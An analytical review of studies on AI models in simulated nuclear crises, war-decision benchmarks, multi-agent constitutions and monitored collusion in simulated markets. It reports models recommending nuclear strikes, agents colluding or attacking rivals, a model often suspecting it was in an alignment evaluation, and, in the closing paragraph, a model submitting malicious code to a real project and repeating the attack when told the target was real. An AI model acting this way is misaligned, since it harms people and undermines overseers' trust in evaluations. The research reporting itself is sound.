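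However, Payne's deadline scenarios differed from the open-ended ones in more than their deadlines. In one deadline scenario, Payne told the models that the side that struck first would probably survive, while the side that hesitated faced annihilation. Another included an instruction to consider every option despite the nuclear taboo. The open-ended scenarios were about alliances and shifts in power. Payne acknowledges that the design cannot fully separate the effect of time pressure from that of these stories.

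Other parts of the set-up also encouraged escalation. One state was always the aggressor. One leader's profile described him as unpredictable, with a high tolerance for risk, and the other's described him as worried about appearing weak. In each turn, the side that escalated further gained territory, and a large enough lead won the game. Threats against cities had their full effect on territory only after one side crossed the nuclear threshold.

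The scoring also left out the harm that war does to both sides, which is the main reason to compromise. Payne's states lost military forces by fighting, but the side with more territory won, however much destruction it had caused. The two sides also had no option to divide the territory by agreement. The models' refusal to concede is therefore weak evidence of how they would bargain when both sides could gain from a deal.

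But the set-up did not force every crisis to turn nuclear. When GPT-5.2 played against itself in a dispute about alliances, neither side went beyond hinting at nuclear use in 40 turns. Its restraint worked only while the other side was also restrained. When Claude played against itself in a contest between a rising and a declining power, the crisis went nuclear by turn 4 and ended on turn 7. These are single games with different scenarios, but they fit Altman and colleagues' finding that two states need more than similarity to stay at peace.

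### What changes a model's advice

An official might ask a model a single question instead of letting it manage a whole crisis. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) tested how models answer such questions, using 151 scenarios about escalation, arms control and the spread of nuclear weapons. It asked eight models what a named state should do. The models were Claude Sonnet 4.5, DeepSeek-V3.2, ERNIE 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro, GLM-4.7, GPT-5.2, Llama 4 Maverick and Qwen3. Each model answered every version of every question five times, with the options in random order, which produced about 380,000 answers in total.

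In the escalation scenarios, the models recommended a nuclear threat or strike in 8 per cent (ERNIE) to 23 per cent (GLM) of their answers. Most of these answers recommended threats. Every model recommended a strike less than 2 per cent of the time, and Claude never did.

Payne's figure is much higher partly because it counts games in which nuclear weapons were used at least once, rather than individual decisions to use them. An average game in that study contained about 31 decisions. If each had a 2 per cent chance of nuclear use, 47 per cent of games would include it at least once (1 − 0.98 to the power of 31). That is about half of Payne's 95 per cent. The broader definition of use, the scoring and the pressure of an opponent who responds could all contribute to the rest.

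The models often gave different answers when asked the same question again. All five answers to an escalation question matched in only 43 per cent of cases, and in 24 per cent a model recommended a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. An official who asked a model only once would not know whether the answer was typical.

The advice also depended on which country was asking. On average, the models recommended nuclear options 31 per cent of the time for North Korea, 20 per cent for Pakistan and 10 per cent for the United States. France's rate was close to Russia's and China's was just below Britain's, so the models did not simply divide democracies from autocracies. Jensen and colleagues note that some differences may reflect real policy, because Pakistan threatens early nuclear use to deter a conventional attack. Adding sentences about a threat to the state's survival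 and the possibility of a nuclear strike had less effect, raising the rate by at most 8 percentage points.

When they could choose only between cooperating and refusing, GLM and Gemini advised against cooperation on arms control about 70 per cent of the time. In a small follow-up, Jensen and colleagues let the models reject both options. The models did so in 14 of 24 answers, and each time they proposed cooperating on certain conditions. Real agreements consist largely of such conditions, so the original figures probably exaggerate the models' opposition to arms control.

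An older experiment is more informative about what makes a model favour war. Chupilkin (2025), in *The Prompt War*, asked GPT-4o mini to score its willingness to order a military intervention from 0 to 100. The experiment used five scenarios and every combination of seven factors, with 100 runs of each, for 64,000 answers. These are the average effects:

| Change in the scenario | Effect on the score |
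|---|---|
| Domestic support of 65% instead of 25% | +25.6 |
| Chance of victory at least 70% instead of at most 30% | +22.9 |
| Universal instead of limited international condemnation | −8.9 |
| More deaths among the invader's troops | −7.6 |
| Greater economic damage | −6.5 |
| More civilian deaths | −5.7 |
| Opportunity about to close | +1.1 |

International condemnation had a larger effect than any of the material or human losses, which suggests that norms can influence a model's advice even without a penalty. Domestic support had nearly three times the effect of condemnation, but it restrains a leader only when the public opposes the war. These comparisons also depend on the size of the changes, so a shift in support from 45 to 50 per cent might have mattered less than universal condemnation.

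The weak effect of a closing opportunity, which looks like evidence against the fear behind preventive war, did not hold for every model. Chupilkin repeated one scenario, modelled on Russia's invasion of Ukraine, with four other models. For Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a closing opportunity added 19 points, more than any other factor. A high chance of victory made the same model less willing to invade, which is hard to explain. GPT-4o averaged 2.1 and GPT-4o mini averaged 32.7, although both came from the same developer. Chupilkin calls the results remarkably consistent across models. That fits the effects of domestic support and international condemnation, which moved every model in the same direction, but not the results as a whole.

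### Written rules and enforced ones

A model specification is supposed to restrain an AI system through its wording. *Evolving Interpretable Constitutions for Multi-Agent Coordination* (Kumar, Saito and colleagues, 2026) tested how well wording restrains agents that have a reason to hurt each other. Six agents in two teams gathered materials on a small grid for 40 turns, and could steal from or attack one another. Every ten turns, the game eliminated the agent that had contributed least to its team's project, so an agent could improve its chance of survival by harming a rival.

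Kumar and colleagues tested four short constitutions, giving all six agents the same one each time. They wrote one with instructions to sabotage and hoard, and another with instructions to be helpful, harmless and honest. They asked Claude Opus 4.5 to write the third. For the fourth, an AI model repeatedly rewrote the rules, and a computer search kept the versions under which the agents did best. Each constitution's score combined productivity and survival, minus a penalty for conflict.

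| Constitution | Rule on aggression | Conflict | Project completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial | Attack or steal whenever possible | 100% | 26% |
| Helpful, harmless, honest | Never harm others | 0% | 30% |
| Written by Claude | No attacks unless survival demands it | 9% | 51% |
| Evolved | No aggression unless attacked | 0% | 91% |

The evolved constitution more than doubled the plain one's overall score, from 0.249 to 0.556, but it did not make the agents more peaceful, because the plain rule against harm had already eliminated conflict. The whole gain came from productivity, largely because the evolved rules required agents to deliver materials immediately. Agents spent 62 per cent of their actions on communication under the plain rules, compared with 0.9 per cent under the evolved ones. Messages used up a turn in this game, whereas they were free in Chupilkin's.

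Some violence returned under Claude's constitution, which made an exception for survival. The 9 per cent in the table is a score on the study's conflict scale, and only 0.6 per cent of the agents' actions were aggressive. Still, states usually justify war as a matter of survival, so a sovereignty rule for AI models with the same exception might fail when it was most needed. The experiment did not test the exception separately, and Claude's constitution differed from the others in several ways, so the exception may not explain the violence.

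Because every agent had the same rules, Kumar and colleagues could not show whether peaceful agents would survive among aggressive ones. The agents' constitutions were also instructions in a prompt rather than rules trained into the model, so an operator could replace them.

In *Institutional AI* (2026), Marcantonio Bracale Syrnikov, Federico Pierucci and colleagues had AI models run competing firms in a simulated market where the firms could profit by colluding. A written ban did not reliably reduce collusion. When the researchers instead had a system monitor the firms and penalise them for signs of collusion, the share of runs with severe collusion fell from 50 to 5.6 per cent.

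The two experiments' results may differ because an attack is unmistakable, while collusion can develop through many ordinary business decisions. A model can follow a ban on attacking without interpreting it. By this reasoning, written rules should work better against a missile strike than against a slow build-up of forces or an intrusion that might be mistaken for espionage.

Enforcement also changes what an agent gains by breaking the rule. In Chupilkin's attack-or-wait game, a ban without a penalty would still leave an agent best off attacking while the other waits. A large enough penalty could make peace stable, as in Fearon's deployment example.

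So enforcement probably matters more than wording when breaking a rule is profitable and violations are hard to recognise. But the simulated market had a monitor that could observe and penalise every firm, and no authority has that power over the United States and China. Wording still matters, because a monitor can penalise only what the rules allow it to identify as a violation.

### From simulated crises to real ones

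The models were trained on much of what people have written about strategy, so when their behavior matches theories of war, they may be repeating those theories instead of providing independent evidence for them. In Chupilkin's games with a known end, Gemini named backward induction and worked through it step by step. Payne's models wrote about credibility and escalation ladders in the language of Cold War strategists. Payne also suggests that writings which treat tactical nuclear weapons as usable could have made the models more likely to use them.

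Neither Chupilkin's game nor Payne's crises had human players for comparison. Max Lamparth and colleagues reported in 2024 that models could be more aggressive than national security experts in a simulated crisis between the United States and China, but that study used much older models. Real governments also consist of many people who argue, delay and refuse orders. *Toward a Science of AI Agent Societies* (Lee, Bu and colleagues, 2026) argues that two or three agents are too few to produce the collective behaviour of a society, even if each has its own goals and acts independently.

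Results also go out of date quickly. OpenAI had moved from GPT-5.2 to GPT-6.2 Astra within nine months of Payne's paper. GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini behaved so differently that it is unsafe to assume a newer model will behave like an older one, or a military version like the public one. Researchers can repeat these experiments cheaply, but that helps only if they have access to the models governments use.

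Models may also behave differently when they recognise a test. The UK AI Security Institute reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) that, in 96 per cent of cases, a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation. The instructions given to Chupilkin's agents called the situation a game. A model might use nuclear weapons more freely in what it takes for fiction than it would recommend to a real president, or hold back if it suspects a safety test, so the results could err in either direction.

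Telling a model that the stakes are real may not solve this problem. In July 2026, during another test, Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project. The institute later replayed the scenario and told the model that its target was a real person with no connection to the test. *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (October 2026) reports that the model attacked just as often, although when asked separately, it often said that such an attack would be harmful.
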